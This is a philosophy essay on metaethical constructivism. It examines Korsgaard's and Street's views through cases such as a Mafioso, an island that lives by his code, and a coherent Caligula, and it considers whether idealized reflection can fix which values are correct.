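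This defence needs a way to tell when reflection is inadequate. If reflection is inadequate whenever it leaves someone in the Mafia, we have to know which values are correct before we can say who has reflected properly, and we can't use reflection to discover them. A better answer would identify a step that an observer could see the Mafioso had skipped, without knowing where it leads. Korsgaard suggests asking why the code matters. But the Mafioso may have asked this already, and concluded that it matters because his father lived by it and men without honour are contemptible. A Kantian has to show that this answer is incomplete, not just that it is unpleasant.

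The defence may also make it harder to blame him. *The Sources and Stances of Moral Normativity* reports the Kant scholar Hannah Ginsborg's complaint that Korsgaard treats actions arising from non-moral identities as "not free". A man who overcomes his affection for his cousin to do what he thinks is required of him seems more in command of himself than most people. If he isn't acting freely, it is unclear why anyone should blame him for the killing.

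In *Morality as consistency in living*, Allan Gibbard (1999) questions whether consistency is enough to give us morality. Consistency excludes combinations of commitments without settling which of them should go. If the Mafioso is torn between the code and his cousin, he can become consistent by leaving the mob or by ceasing to care about his cousin. (Constructivists who follow Hume accept that even a Caligula bent on causing suffering could be perfectly coherent.) Korsgaard can accept Gibbard's point if valuing humanity is the one commitment that nobody can drop, because consistency would then require the Mafioso to drop the code. Otherwise, he might reflect for as long as possible and still resolve the conflict in favor of the code.

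### A society that shares the code

Cohen's Mafioso lives in a country where most people regard him as a criminal. He is presumably also a father and perhaps a Catholic, and these other identities might give him grounds for doubt. Brown discusses a similar reply by the French philosopher Vincent Descombes, who considers Elizabeth Anscombe's example of trapped Nazis who are certain to die and decide that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour killing Jews. Descombes observes that real Nazis are never only Nazis. One might be a university rector who believes that a good rector serves the party. He would be mistaken, because a rector's job is to promote learning, whatever he or the party thinks. But, as Brown objects, the rector might understand this and still care more about being a good Nazi.

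Rival identities therefore give a person a starting point for changing his mind, though they don't guarantee that he will. A whole society might lack even that starting point. Imagine an island where everyone lives by the Mafioso's code. Mothers teach it to their children, priests bless it, and schoolmasters train boys not to inform. A man who informs expects his relatives to kill him and thinks they would be right. The islanders have heard that foreigners live differently, and they have discussed it, but they find nothing in themselves that conflicts with the code.

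Descombes's reply doesn't help much here. He could say that a doctor who lets an informer bleed to death is a bad doctor, whatever the islanders think. But the islanders may have no doctors in that sense, only men who treat their friends' wounds.

The islander can still make Velleman's leap, but it is much harder for him. A Mafioso in Palermo can imagine living like his brother-in-law who sells shoes. Velleman remarks that a defector might need the Witness Protection Program, but the islander has no other society at home to hide in. To imagine living outside the code, he would have to invent an alternative that he has never seen anyone live. And since his particular identities all agree with one another, only a conflict with his humanity could make him irrational.

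In principle, neither Korsgaard's reply nor Mitchell-Yellin's needs a rival identity, because the islanders are human beings who need reasons like everyone else. They also have occasion to ask Korsgaard's normative question, because their code can require a man to shoot his cousin. But little on the island would lead him towards her answer. On her theory, his fondness for his cousin gives him a reason only if he endorses it, and every role he has been brought up to value requires him to overcome it.

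She says that "the rest of us" should try to bring the Mafioso to where he can see that he can't go on living this way. The islanders have no one among them to do this. If the argument about humanity is sound, they are all mistaken. But on her account their obligations to kill are real until they find this out, which might take centuries.

Even a sound argument would leave much of the islanders' outlook unchanged. Suppose they give up killing but still despise men who cry or read books. O'Shea complains that if only endorsement matters once people have met the demands of morality, too much of life depends on the conditions that formed their preferences. Korsgaard could ask whether the islanders' contempt is compatible with valuing humanity. If it is, she can criticise it only for clashing with something else they care about, and we are supposing that there is no such clash.

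Brown would ask whether living up to a role promotes the well-being of the person who has it and of others. The islanders' code would probably fail this test, but a constructivist would have to explain why well-being should matter so much to people who care more about honour.

Other constructivists look for the fault in how people live together. David Copp, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls society-based constructivism, holds that the true moral standards are those it would be rational for a society to choose, given its needs, values and circumstances. The islanders could then be wrong without feeling any inner conflict, for example if feuds keep killing their sons and driving away trade. But if they keep the peace at home and kill only when they raid the mainland, the code might serve their society very well. The people with the most cause to object would be the mainlanders,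 whose needs and values don't set the standard.

O'Neill's requirement does take the mainlanders into account, since nobody could expect them to adopt a principle of letting islanders rob and kill them. She would have more trouble condemning what the islanders do to their own informers. Killing an informer destroys his agency, but if everyone keeps quiet, nobody dies under the principle that informers must die, and countries with the death penalty have principles of the same form. She could object that the islanders live under coercion, but she would then have to explain why their threat is unacceptable when a state's threat to imprison murderers, which is also coercive, is acceptable.

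## Humean constructivism and the coherent immoralist

Korsgaard can fault the islanders only if being an agent commits them to valuing humanity. Sharon Street thinks that being an agent commits people to no particular value. When people reflect, they can test each of their values against their other values, and where they end up depends on where they began. Street calls this view Humean constructivism, and she accepts that it implies a thoroughly coherent sadist has good reason to torture people.

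Her definition comes from a 2008 article, and Guardo quotes it in full. For a fact to be a reason for someone to do something is for the judgement that it is a reason to withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. Rain is a reason for a postman to wear boots if the judgement that it is one holds up in the light of everything else he takes himself to have reason to do. He needn't carry out the scrutiny himself. As Greif explains, Street means an objective relation among a person's values and the facts, so the postman has the reasons he has whether or not he ever thinks about them. (Street treats valuing something and judging that one has reasons concerning it as the same thing.)

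### What scrutiny involves

If the rules of scrutiny favoured kind values over cruel ones, Street would be assuming a moral truth instead of constructing it. She therefore admits only rules that are part of what it is to value something. Suppose a woman says that she must get to Rome at once, knows that she can get there only by plane, and insists that she has no reason to board one. Street thinks that the woman hasn't really judged that she must get to Rome, much as someone without children isn't really a parent, and not that she has misjudged her reasons. Similarly, no one who is fully aware of what he is doing can judge both that he has a reason to do something and that he has none. Greif notes that Street says little else about the procedure, except that it must take account of ordinary facts.

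The ordinary facts make a large difference to what reasons a person has, though. If the traveller doesn't know that flying is the only way to reach Rome in time, she still has a reason to fly, because her aim and the facts together give her one. Similarly, a man who values his life has reason to let surgeons amputate a diseased leg that will otherwise kill him. *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010) explains that Street uses his case to separate judgements about reasons from desires, by which she means passing whims. He can want both to live and to keep the leg, but he can't judge that he must live while judging that he has no reason to have the operation.

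A longer example shows how scrutiny can eliminate a value. Ruth, a widow, takes herself to have strong reasons to do three things:

- stay in the farmhouse where she brought up her children
- see her grandson every week
- never accept help from anybody

Ruth's sight is failing and she will soon have to stop driving. The farmhouse is nine miles from the nearest shop, and her grandson lives in town. She can stay in the house and go on seeing him only if she lets a neighbour drive her, which her rule against accepting help forbids. Street settles such conflicts in favour of the judgement that is more deeply the person's own, meaning the one held more strongly and closer to the centre of that person's web of values. Ruth's love of the house is bound up with her marriage, her children and most of what she does all day. Her refusal of help rests on little except a belief that people who accept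 help end up losing their homes, and in her case refusing it would lose her the house. So the rule gives way to her love of the house. Ruth was wrong about what she had reason to do, and she would have been wrong even if she had never worked it out.

Now suppose Ruth valued self-reliance most, and liked the house mainly because she could manage there alone. The same facts and rules would then give her conclusive reason to sell it and move somewhere within walking distance of the shops and her grandson.

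The rule about depth causes trouble for Street, who says that her theory smuggles in no values. She defends the rule by saying that a person is, in an important sense, to be identified with her strongest and most central values. *Applications in Metaethics* replies that this defense brings in a substantive claim, that who someone is determines what she has reason to do. Greif adds that people who act on their weaker values are still valuing, though perhaps badly, so the rule can't be part of what valuing is.

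These objections deserve a better answer than Street gives, and one of Greif's cases shows why they matter. A closeted lesbian cares a great deal about living as a lesbian, but she also fears rejection, belongs to a religion that condemns homosexuality, and half shares its view of her. Each of these competing commitments is weaker than the value she hides. The idea of valuing doesn't determine whether they together outweigh it, so Street cannot say what the woman has reason to do without a further assumption about how to add values up.

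### Caligula

Greif reports that Street illustrates the role of starting values with two imaginary organisms. One values only its survival and the other only its death, and each comes across a poisonous plant. The first has reason to leave the plant alone, and the second has reason to eat it. Neither is mistaken in its basic value, because neither has another value to test it against. Human beings have many values and can test each against the rest, but they too begin with values they didn't choose, and someone who began with very different ones might have very different reasons. Street writes that normative truth "must always be relativized to a particular practical point of view", a line the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

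The relevant point of view is that of the person whose reasons are being discussed, not that of the speaker. If Ruth's son says she has reason to accept a lift and her daughter says she doesn't, one of them is wrong, and Ruth's values and the facts determine which. People can therefore really disagree about someone's reasons. Greif still classes the theory as a form of individual relativism, which seems fair, because under the theory any reasons that everybody shares are shared by luck.

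Street once made an exception for constructivism itself, which she thought followed from every possible point of view. Guardo argues that Street can't make this exception, because she also holds that people's reasons for belief depend on their standpoints. Street's argument for constructivism relies on ordinary standards for choosing between scientific hypotheses, and a sufficiently odd believer might not accept those standards. Guardo doesn't think this matters much in practice, because the realists Street wants to persuade accept them.

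Humean constructivism's hardest case is an ideally coherent Caligula, an emperor whose overriding aim is to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs about his victims, and he tortures them because he knows how much it hurts. He also has no competing commitment that could lead him to revise his aim on reflection, such as love for a sister who hates cruelty or a wish for decent people to admire him. Street accepts that this man would have conclusive reason to torture people for fun.

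She argues for this partly by elimination. Humean constructivism, she writes, is "what we are forced to" once realism and the Kantian versions have failed. Her main argument against realism concerns how evolution shaped our values. Against Korsgaard, she objects in a passage Bagnoli quotes that the argument for valuing humanity strays from constructivism's main idea that people have reasons only from the point of view of someone who already counts some things as reasons. If that is right, nobody can strip away all of Caligula's particular values and ask what he would still have reason to value, because no standpoint would be left from which to answer.

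Street also argues that such characters seem less mistaken once we imagine them properly. She discusses an ideally coherent anorexic who values a trim figure above everything else, including her life. The woman has all the facts, and she has no deeper commitment that counts against this aim. Street suggests that, after long talks to make sure of this, we might say to her, "Go for it." Few if any real patients fit that description.

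Another of Street's examples is Derek Parfit's man who cares about pain except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. Street imagines him becoming so detached on Tuesdays that pain hardly makes him suffer, which makes his indifference look sensible. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that this changes the case. Suppose he must choose between agony on Tuesday and moderate pain on Wednesday, and a machine will make him believe on Tuesday that it is Wednesday, so his detachment can't help him. If he is really indifferent to future Tuesdays, he will choose the agony, and that seems as irrational as ever.

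The same worry applies to Caligula. Extra detail may make him seem more alien, but it doesn't make his victims suffer less. It is also easier to say "go for it" to someone whose aim will hurt only herself. Street can point out that Caligula's reasons don't oblige anybody else to tolerate him. Most people's values give them excellent reason to overthrow him and lock him up, and they may hate him, but they can't truthfully tell him that he has reason to stop.

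### Love and authority

People may worry that their moral commitments will seem arbitrary once they accept that they could have started out like Caligula. Street answers with a comparison to love. A man may know that he met his wife only because he missed a train, and that he would otherwise have married someone else. Knowing this doesn't weaken his attachment to her or make him think he has less reason to sit with her in hospital. Street thinks moral commitment can be just as contingent as his love, and just as compelling.

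According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Michael Bratman replied that we should distinguish between love's power to motivate people and its normative authority. The comparison shows that a commitment can continue to motivate someone who knows it is an accident, but so can an obsession. Korsgaard's lawyer could not stop hating herself at the thought of destroying the will, yet she still doubted that she had reason to heed that feeling.

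Street can answer that, on her theory, a commitment gets its authority from the support of a person's other values. The husband who asks whether he ought to stay can consider his promises, his children and his idea of a good life. An obsession usually lacks such support. This is enough to distinguish love from obsession, though it won't satisfy anyone who thinks the whole set of values needs its own authority.

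The comparison is also weak because the husband doesn't think that everyone else should love his wife, whereas someone who condemns torture usually thinks that everyone has reason not to torture. Bagnoli argues that Street's kind of constructivism can't make sense of ethical judgements that are meant to have this universal authority. Street could say that such judgements are false, or that they hold for nearly everyone because of what human beings have in common. Either answer requires people to revise what they thought they were saying when they condemned Caligula.

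### Too many reasons and too few

In *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, Levy calls it a familiar complaint that constructivism gives people both too many reasons and too few. Caligula has a reason that he shouldn't have. A man who walks past a drowning child and doesn't think he has any reason to save her seems to have none, even if saving her would require no sacrifice.

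Street can explain why most real passers-by have a reason to rescue the child. A man who would be frantic if his own daughter fell in, and who thinks that strangers ought to help her, probably has values that support rescuing this child too. He may have a reason to save this child even though he hasn't noticed it. But if a man's concern stops at his own family, Street cannot say he has a reason to save the child unless some other value of his requires it. If he is coherent, she must accept that his indifference is not a mistake, just as she accepts that Caligula's cruelty is not.

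Levy adds a problem about people who are not coherent at all. Suppose you judge that you ought to have soup rather than salad for lunch, and also that you ought to have salad rather than soup. You hold both judgements weakly and know that you can have only one dish. On Street's account, two judgements that contradict each other so directly are not genuine judgements, so they create no reasons. You then have no reason to choose either dish, although both are cheap, filling and pleasant.

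You also judge that you ought to have some lunch, but this doesn't give you a reason to choose either dish, because Street's rule gives people reasons to take only the necessary means to their ends, and neither dish is necessary. If she extended the rule to all sufficient means, it would produce unwanted reasons, such as a reason to kill yourself because that would also end your hunger. She could exclude means that a person judges there is no reason to take. Levy answers that the same exclusion ought then to apply to necessary means, so the traveller who sees no reason to board a plane would lose her reason to go to Rome.

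The lunch case is a weaker objection than the drowning child case. It is rather contrived, as it requires you to see the contradiction and go on affirming both sides. It also requires that you don't treat the taste or price of either dish as a reason to choose it, and someone so indifferent to food may well have no reason to prefer anything on the menu. Levy anticipates this and says that you, unlike Caligula, are confused and need guidance. That is true, but a friend could guide you by getting you to drop one of the judgements, and Street can explain why you should.

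### Learning that one valued wrongly

People sometimes look back on what they used to value and conclude that they were wrong. Gary Jaeger argued in 2015 that Humean constructivism can't accommodate reasons that people discover only in hindsight, because their values have changed. Greif develops the objection with the example of Alex, a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who now deeply regrets having belonged to it:

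1. If Alex is right to regret joining, he had conclusive reason at the time not to join.
2. According to Street, he had that reason only if it followed from the values he held then, together with the facts.
3. It may not have followed from them.
4. In that case, he is wrong to regret joining.

Street can often deny that the third step applies. Alex may have believed falsehoods about black people, or he may already have cared about kindness and fairness without applying those values to his politics. Many real converts describe their past in one of these ways. But Greif asks us to suppose that Alex had the facts right and was racist at heart, and that nothing in him was strong enough to count decisively against his racism. In that case, his younger self seems to have made no mistake about his reasons.

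A Humean might say that Alex's regret expresses his present values and isn't really a verdict on the past. Greif rightly asks why it should then seem to be about the past. A better reply would be that Alex can regret what he did even if he had no reason at the time to act differently. By his present standards, what he did to people was terrible, so he can wish with all his heart that he hadn't done it, as he might wish that a flood had never happened. He also has reason now to make amends. However, Alex probably feels guilty about his past, as he wouldn't about a flood. Guilt seems to involve the thought that he should have acted differently, which the Humean must say is false.

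Greif goes too far in thinking that the same problem extends to the future, so that people can't legitimately set long-term goals for who they want to become. If Ruth values patience, she has reason now to take steps that will make her more patient in ten years. Street's theory only prevents her from using today's values to settle what a very different future Ruth will have reason to do.

### Reasoning with other people

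Alex probably changed through contact with other people rather than by checking his values against one another in private. Someone may have argued with him, or he may have got to know people he had been taught to despise. Critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey complain that Street neglects this social side of morality, including how reasoning helps people agree and coordinate what they do. Several philosophers sympathetic to Hume have tried to account for it.

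James Lenman rules out torture for fun by appealing to what people can justify when they deliberate together as members of a lasting community. To take part, a person has to integrate her commitments from one year to the next, and the community's procedure embodies ideals of freedom and equality. On this view, Caligula's reign is a political collapse and need not involve any defect in his reflection. That seems a sensible description of a tyrant, but it gives up the hope of showing Caligula that he is mistaken by his own standards. It also leaves open what to say about the islanders, who have deliberated together for generations and agree about informers. Lenman could object that their deliberations are neither free nor equal, but he would then be relying on ideals that the islanders don't accept. He treats constructivism as a view within ethics partly because it has to start from moral ideas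 of that kind.

Julia Driver and Dale Dorsey appeal instead to what human beings share. Driver starts from the fact that people are social and need to make themselves intelligible to one another. If each of us praised and blamed only according to our own interests and affections, we could hardly talk about anyone's conduct, so we learn to correct for our own position and apply general rules. Caligula's victims can agree that he is cruel without sharing one another's interests. But the Stanford Encyclopedia objects that Driver leaves "human nature" rather vague and needs to explain why creatures capable of sympathy have reason to be guided by it.

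Dorsey's version draws on Hume's writing on taste. Dorsey holds that individual attitudes are constructed from an evaluative nature that all humans share, so some moral reasons apply to everyone. On his view, the immoralist may be coherent but defeats himself by undermining our shared understanding of ourselves as socially productive beings. Dorsey also requires people to be acquainted with what they judge. The islanders might fail this requirement, since none of them has ever seen anyone live without the code. Caligula is harder to disqualify, because he is well acquainted with suffering. If he replies that he has no interest in being socially productive, Dorsey has to say that Caligula's humanity matters more to his reasons than his actual values do, which moves Dorsey's view partway back towards Korsgaard's.

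Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, appeals to history as well as human nature. Maclure compares values to money and football tournaments, which depend on people's beliefs and practices but which no individual can abolish by ceasing to believe in them. People built up principles such as equal human dignity by disagreeing, making claims of justice and writing the results into law. A Caligula born into a democracy therefore violates real norms, whatever he values. Maclure finds it hard to imagine how such a society could give up equal dignity except through a seizure of power. But people can also give up a principle gradually and without being forced, and the new norms will then be as independent of any one person's opinion as the old ones were.

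Street herself later looked for something that every agent has reason to accept. In work published in 2016, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, she suggests that ethics could be objective if it were the best or only solution to a problem that all agents face. Her candidate is the problem of attachment and loss, which arises because anyone who values something can lose it. Drawing on Buddhist thought, she proposes that people can escape this vulnerability by identifying with "pure awareness", a standpoint that belongs to no particular person, and that compassion follows from doing so. The resulting ethics does not use the concepts of right, wrong and obligation.

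If Street's argument worked, even Caligula would have reason to become compassionate, because he too can lose what he values. But he might prefer other solutions, such as acquiring more power or caring about fewer things, and Street would need to show that hers is better by his own standards. Critics also doubt that people could adopt such an impersonal standpoint without becoming alienated from their own lives.

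### When the standpoint itself changes

Street tests a judgement against a person's other judgements, but her definition gives no guidance for cases where most of those judgements have been replaced. Suppose a young teacher moves from the mainland to the Mafioso's island, believing that killing an informer is murder. Thirty years later he lives by the code, has no relevant false beliefs, and finds nothing in his outlook that counts against it. His cousin then talks to the police. The teacher has conclusive reason to spare his cousin by the values he arrived with, but conclusive reason to shoot him by the values he has now.

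On the natural reading of Street's definition, whether the teacher is right depends on his present values. Greif points out that a mistake can then become correct through its own effects. Suppose that in his second year the teacher concluded that his dislike of violence was only cowardice, and that this was a mistake by his own standards at the time. He dropped the value, and his later judgements changed as a result. By the end, none of his remaining values supports the one he should have kept, so on this reading he is right to live without it.

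It may even be unclear whether someone has made a mistake or has changed his values. Greif describes a smoker who values his health more than his cigarettes, says "To hell with it!" and goes on smoking. He may be failing to live up to his values, or he may have acquired new ones, and Street provides no way to tell. *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* raises a similar doubt about a surgeon who has devoted his life to the sick and is offered a fortune to botch an operation. Taking the money would betray almost everything he has cared about, unless he treats the offer as a chance to become a different kind of person.

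Judging a change by the person's old values would protect the teacher, but it would also make Alex's conversion away from the Klan count as a corruption, one he would have reason to undo if he could. It is also hard to say which earlier standpoint should have this privilege, since by twenty-five the teacher had already given up many of the values he held at fifteen.

A compromise would be to consult only the values that have survived the change. If the teacher still cares about his pupils, or about telling the truth, those values might give him some reason to doubt the code. But the more thorough the change, the fewer such values remain, so this test is weakest where people would most want to rely on it. Parfit's man is an extreme case. In one version of the story, his preferences change at midnight, and he wakes on Tuesday horrified by the operation he booked on Monday. His Monday self and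 his Tuesday self can each be coherent and well informed, and each would overrule the other.

Most people would say that Alex came to see something that the teacher lost sight of. Street's rules about means, consistency and facts can't justify that distinction, because both men satisfy them before and after the change.

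## What reflection must be like for its result to count

Alex, the teacher and Caligula all hold values that they would keep on further reflection. How much this matters depends on what the reflection consists of. Let R be a procedure of reflection that takes a set of values and returns a revised set. A set of values v is stable under R when R(v) = v, meaning that the procedure leaves v unchanged. We call a person's endorsement of their values stable, relative to R, when those values are stable under R.

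### Stable under what?

Suppose Marta has a view on three questions: whether children should nurse their ageing parents themselves, whether family matters more than career, and whether it is wrong to settle far from home. The traditional answer to each is yes. Marta reflects by checking each of her answers against the other two. She changes an answer if both of the others differ from it, and otherwise keeps it.

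If she starts with yes, yes, no, her third answer conflicts with the other two, so she changes it and ends up with three yeses. If she starts with yes, no, no, she ends up with three noes. Both results are stable. Of the eight possible sets of starting answers, the four with at least two yeses lead to the traditional result, and the other four lead to the modern one.

A small push before Marta reflects can therefore decide which beliefs she ends up with. Suppose she starts with yes, yes, no, and her employer wants her to move abroad. He arranges for her to keep meeting people who regret having put their families first, until she no longer thinks that family matters more than career. She now starts from yes, no, no, so when she reflects, she also gives up the belief that she should nurse her mother, which he never mentioned, and more reflection of the same kind will not restore it.

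Marta's brother refuses to reflect. His procedure returns whatever values he has unchanged, so R(v) = v for every v. All his values are therefore stable, including any that contradict one another.

Requiring everybody to reach the same result doesn't help. Imagine a pill that replaces all of a person's values with devotion to the company that makes it. Everyone who takes it ends up with the same values, and a second pill changes nothing. If taking the pill counted as reflection, devotion to the company would be the only stable result, and people who had taken the pill would be glad they had.

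Some ways of reflecting have no stable result for some people. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who knows that she will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and being married if she doesn't. If she reflects by fully imagining living whichever life she now prefers, she will change her mind every time.

Stability therefore means little until the constructivist specifies R. She has to explain why Marta's checking is a better candidate for R than her brother's refusal or the pill, and whether it is good enough.

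### The usual requirements

The best-known specification is full information, which philosophers developed mainly as a theory of well-being. It holds that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant about the lives open to her, including what it would feel like to live them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who proposed judging which of two options is better by asking people fully acquainted with both. The theory allows people to be wrong about their own good. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they would make each other miserable, and someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it even though he would love it. Like constructivists, defenders of the theory hold that the informed desire makes the thing good, rather than just revealing that it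 was already good. Sobel thinks his points about well-being carry over to reasons for action.

But probably no one could have all this information. Sobel objected in 1994 that a person could not know by experience what each of her possible first kisses would be like, because after one kiss she would no longer be someone who had never been kissed.

Norlin (1995) reviews two further objections, both by Connie Rosati. The first concerns a woman who freely tells her friends their faults and has no sense of how much this hurts them. A fully informed version of her would have to understand the hurt through empathy, and might therefore want her to stop. But the actual woman has no empathy, so she may not care what this ideal advisor wants, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary self who loves it would. The second objection is that the advisor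 might be unable to want anything. To compare a life of sympathy with a life of resolute obtuseness, she would have to appreciate each from the inside, and each takes a certain sort of person. Someone adaptable enough to do both might have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also points out that the objections apply only if "full" information means everything there is to know. An advisor who knew everything the woman was capable of knowing would still be recognisably her.

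That is a sensible repair, but it creates a problem when the values of a whole public are in doubt, because what people can appreciate depends partly on how they have lived. The islanders who live by the Mafioso's code have never seen a man let an insult pass and keep his self-respect. If we idealize them only within their present capacities, their outlook may stay almost unchanged, but if we go far beyond those capacities, we get advisors they have no obvious reason to listen to.

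Fully informed versions of the same person may also disagree. Suppose that a son spends a month nursing his father and then visits a good care home. The home may seem cold to him, even if the staff are kind. Had he visited it first, the nursing might have seemed a muddle of exhaustion and guilt that the staff could have spared them both. He ends up having seen and learned the same things in either order, but he concludes that sons should nurse their fathers only if the nursing came first. In that case, full information doesn't determine what he would value, and whoever decides what he meets first has some control over it.

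Horne considers two solutions to this kind of problem, one democratic and one modelled on trusteeship, but concludes that the actual person is completely free to choose which ideal self to treat as an authority. Horne thinks some reflective people already deliberate in roughly this way. That may be true, but the actual person's values were the ones in question, and an islander will presumably choose to defer to an ideal islander.

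Philosophers often add that people should reflect with vivid imagination, in a calm mood, coherently and free from pressure. Each of these requirements can bias the result. A man who vividly imagines an operation he needs may refuse it. A wife whose family has told her for years not to make a fuss may see her situation most clearly when she loses her temper. A threat is a form of pressure, but so are a father's disappointment and a friend's persistence, and many people owe some of their better values to these.

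Coherence may be a less neutral requirement than it looks. Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, points out that "incoherent" can mean either inconsistent or merely untidy. A man who loves opera, his dog and a football club, without any theory of what they have in common, has untidy values but not inconsistent ones. Sobel thinks that this untidiness may be a fault, but that nobody should call it irrational without showing that it keeps the man from what he really values.

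As Gibbard argued, consistency also leaves open which side of a conflict should win. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Most people would side with the second desire, but Sobel reports that the philosopher Michael Smith argues Humeans have no good reason to prefer it to whichever desire is stronger.

Anyone who specifies R must judge at some point which ways of changing one's mind are improvements, and neither logic nor a complete list of ordinary facts settles that. Letting each person's own standards determine how she should reflect doesn't avoid this judgment. Her standards may conflict as much as the rest of her values do, and they may seem mistaken, as when a man believes in settling every question by asking his guru. We can't dismiss his belief by saying he wouldn't hold it if he had reflected properly, because proper reflection is what we are trying to define.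 We also can't test the method by asking whether he would approve of it after using it, because the pill passes that test.

### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch, who devised the shmagent, doubts that anyone but a realist can justifiably make such a judgement. His 2005 paper "Why Idealize?", to which Sobel's 2009 article replies, argues against every theory on which idealized responses make things valuable. He compares idealizing a person to maintaining a watch. Charging the battery and cleaning the mechanism make sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, maintenance would be pointless, since "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". Similarly, a realist can prefer the responses of calm, well-informed people because they are more likely to notice what is valuable. Someone who thinks that our responses create value needs a different reason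 to prefer those responses.

Enoch considers several reasons for idealizing. One is that idealized theories give more plausible verdicts than theories based on what people happen to want. He thinks this isn't enough, because a theorist could adjust any number of theories until they gave the verdicts we already accept. Another comes from David Lewis, who observed that we trust our desires more when we have imagined the options fully. Enoch answers that we do so because we believe, perhaps falsely, that imagination helps us find values that are already there.

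Enoch grants that a theorist could admit that ordinary thinking about value is realist and propose to replace it with something better. Sobel notes that many leading defenders of idealization presented their theories as proposals of this kind, so Enoch's concession is large.

Sobel's main reply is an example about ice cream. Suppose a company wants to find out which flavour a customer likes best. It has her cleanse her palate between flavours, makes sure she is equally hungry each time and varies the order. The company can take these precautions without assuming an answer, and can run the test without its staff knowing which flavour is which. The test is meant to uncover an existing fact, but that fact is about what each ice cream tastes like to her, not which one she ought to prefer. Sobel thinks full information works in the same way, and that informed desires have authority because they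 respond to what their objects are really like. If a student wants to be a barrister because he imagines the speeches and not the paperwork, there is a sense in which he doesn't want a barrister's life as it really is.

Enoch also argues that people who tie value to someone's attitudes should stick to her actual attitudes, because the aim was to keep her good from being alien to her. Sobel finds this unconvincing. Visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and it would be strange for a visitor to refuse their advice because it might give her new desires.

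Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and Dorsey has since argued that the central idea of subjectivism does require idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

Sobel's example gives a good reason, independent of realism, to want accurate information, but it doesn't justify the other requirements, such as calm or tidiness. The comparison is weakest for choices that change the person who makes them. Norlin remarks that eating liquorice ice cream doesn't give anyone new tastes, whereas choosing between sympathy and obtuseness means deciding which sensibilities to develop. The company varies the order of the flavours because it assumes the customer has a preference that the order might obscure. But if the son in the earlier example becomes a different man depending on whether he nurses his father before or after he visits the home, there may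 be no underlying preference for a better test to reveal.

### Arbitrary or borrowed

The moral realist Russ Shafer-Landau has pressed a more general dilemma against constructivism. It concerns the rules of R:

1. Either these rules include a moral constraint, such as giving equal weight to everyone's interests, or they don't.
2. If they don't, there is no reason to expect the results to resemble morality.
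3. If they do, then the constraint must have been correct before anyone applied R, so R did not construct it.
4. Therefore, constructivism either makes morality arbitrary or relies on a moral truth that it can't explain.

Restricted constructivists can accept the third step. Rawls explains particular truths about justice with a more general one, that a just society shows the kind of impartiality the original position requires. Southwood calls this "normative" constructivism, and it can start from a truth about justice. Korsgaard and Street have a harder task because they want to explain what it is for something to be a reason, and that explanation can't rely on truths about reasons.

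Kantians reject the dilemma. They think the rules of R come from the nature of reasoning or agency, and so are neither optional nor borrowed from an independent moral order. As with Korsgaard's argument about humanity, it is hard to derive anything as definite as a ban on shooting informers from such rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some interpreters hold that Kant was a constructivist about moral laws' authority over us, but not about their content. That view would make the difficulty easier to avoid, but it gives up the claim that reflection determines which values are correct.

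Julia Markovits's *Moral Reason* (2014) tries to derive moral content from coherence. As Sobel presents the argument, Markovits starts from the idea that what a person values after rational deliberation gives that person reasons, and asks why. It would be dogmatic to say that pomegranates and board games each just happen to give people reasons when they value them. Markovits thinks the only coherent explanation is that people are valuable, and that what valuable creatures rationally value is therefore valuable too. Since other people are valuable in the same way, their ends also give the person reasons. If this argument worked, R would need only a rule of coherence to exclude the immoralist.

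Sobel answers that another explanation is coherent too: each person's rational values give reasons to that person. Markovits objects that someone who cared only about collecting stamps, and dismissed everyone else's sense of what matters, would lack humility. But the stamp collector needn't dismiss it. He can accept that other people's values give them reasons, just as his give him reasons, while denying that theirs give him any. It is hard to find a contradiction in this. A rule of coherence will exclude him only if it already requires people to share one another's reasons, which is what Markovits had to establish.

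Humeans accept that R contains no moral constraint, but deny that this makes it arbitrary. Sobel says it would be arbitrary to count only the desires someone has "on Tuesday or while wearing a hat". Such a rule favours no particular good, but it has nothing to do with what the person cares about. A good procedure reveals her genuine concerns, and she can be wrong about which procedure does that. The man with the guru is mistaken if the guru's answers don't reflect what matters to him, however much he trusts them. Street similarly allows only rules that are part of what it is to value something.

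This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Humeans have no basis for choosing one procedure over another, at least when a person has settled concerns for a procedure to reveal. It does not make the results any more like morality, but Humeans regard Caligula as an unpleasant consequence of their view, not as evidence that R is incomplete.

### Could R exclude manipulation?

A constructivist needs to say what counts as good reflection without first deciding which values it should produce. An obvious rule is that values don't count if manipulation caused them. But if manipulating someone just means leading her away from what she has reason to value, he can't use this rule, because he would need to know the right result before he could tell whether anyone had followed the procedure. He could avoid this circle by defining manipulation in other terms, such as concealment or getting around a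 person's capacity to weigh reasons. He would then have to explain why that kind of influence disqualifies a value when so many other kinds don't.

The ice cream test suggests why reflection must be free from interference. If a member of staff whispers to the customer that people of taste always choose pistachio, her answer may no longer show what she likes. A procedure for finding out what someone cares about has to keep out people who would substitute their own concerns for hers. This rule doesn't depend on which flavour is best, so a Humean can include it. A Kantian can too, and will add that the whisperer wrongs the customer.

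Marta's employer, however, manipulated her before she began to reflect. Nobody interfered while she checked her answers, and her new values are stable under the procedure she used. If R includes full information, she will learn what he did, just as the two daughters found out about the government's campaign. She may be angry enough to return to her old view of family and career, in which case R needs no special rule against manipulation. But she might say that those people's regrets were real and that she is glad to have heard them. She would then hold the same values she would have held if she had met them by chance.

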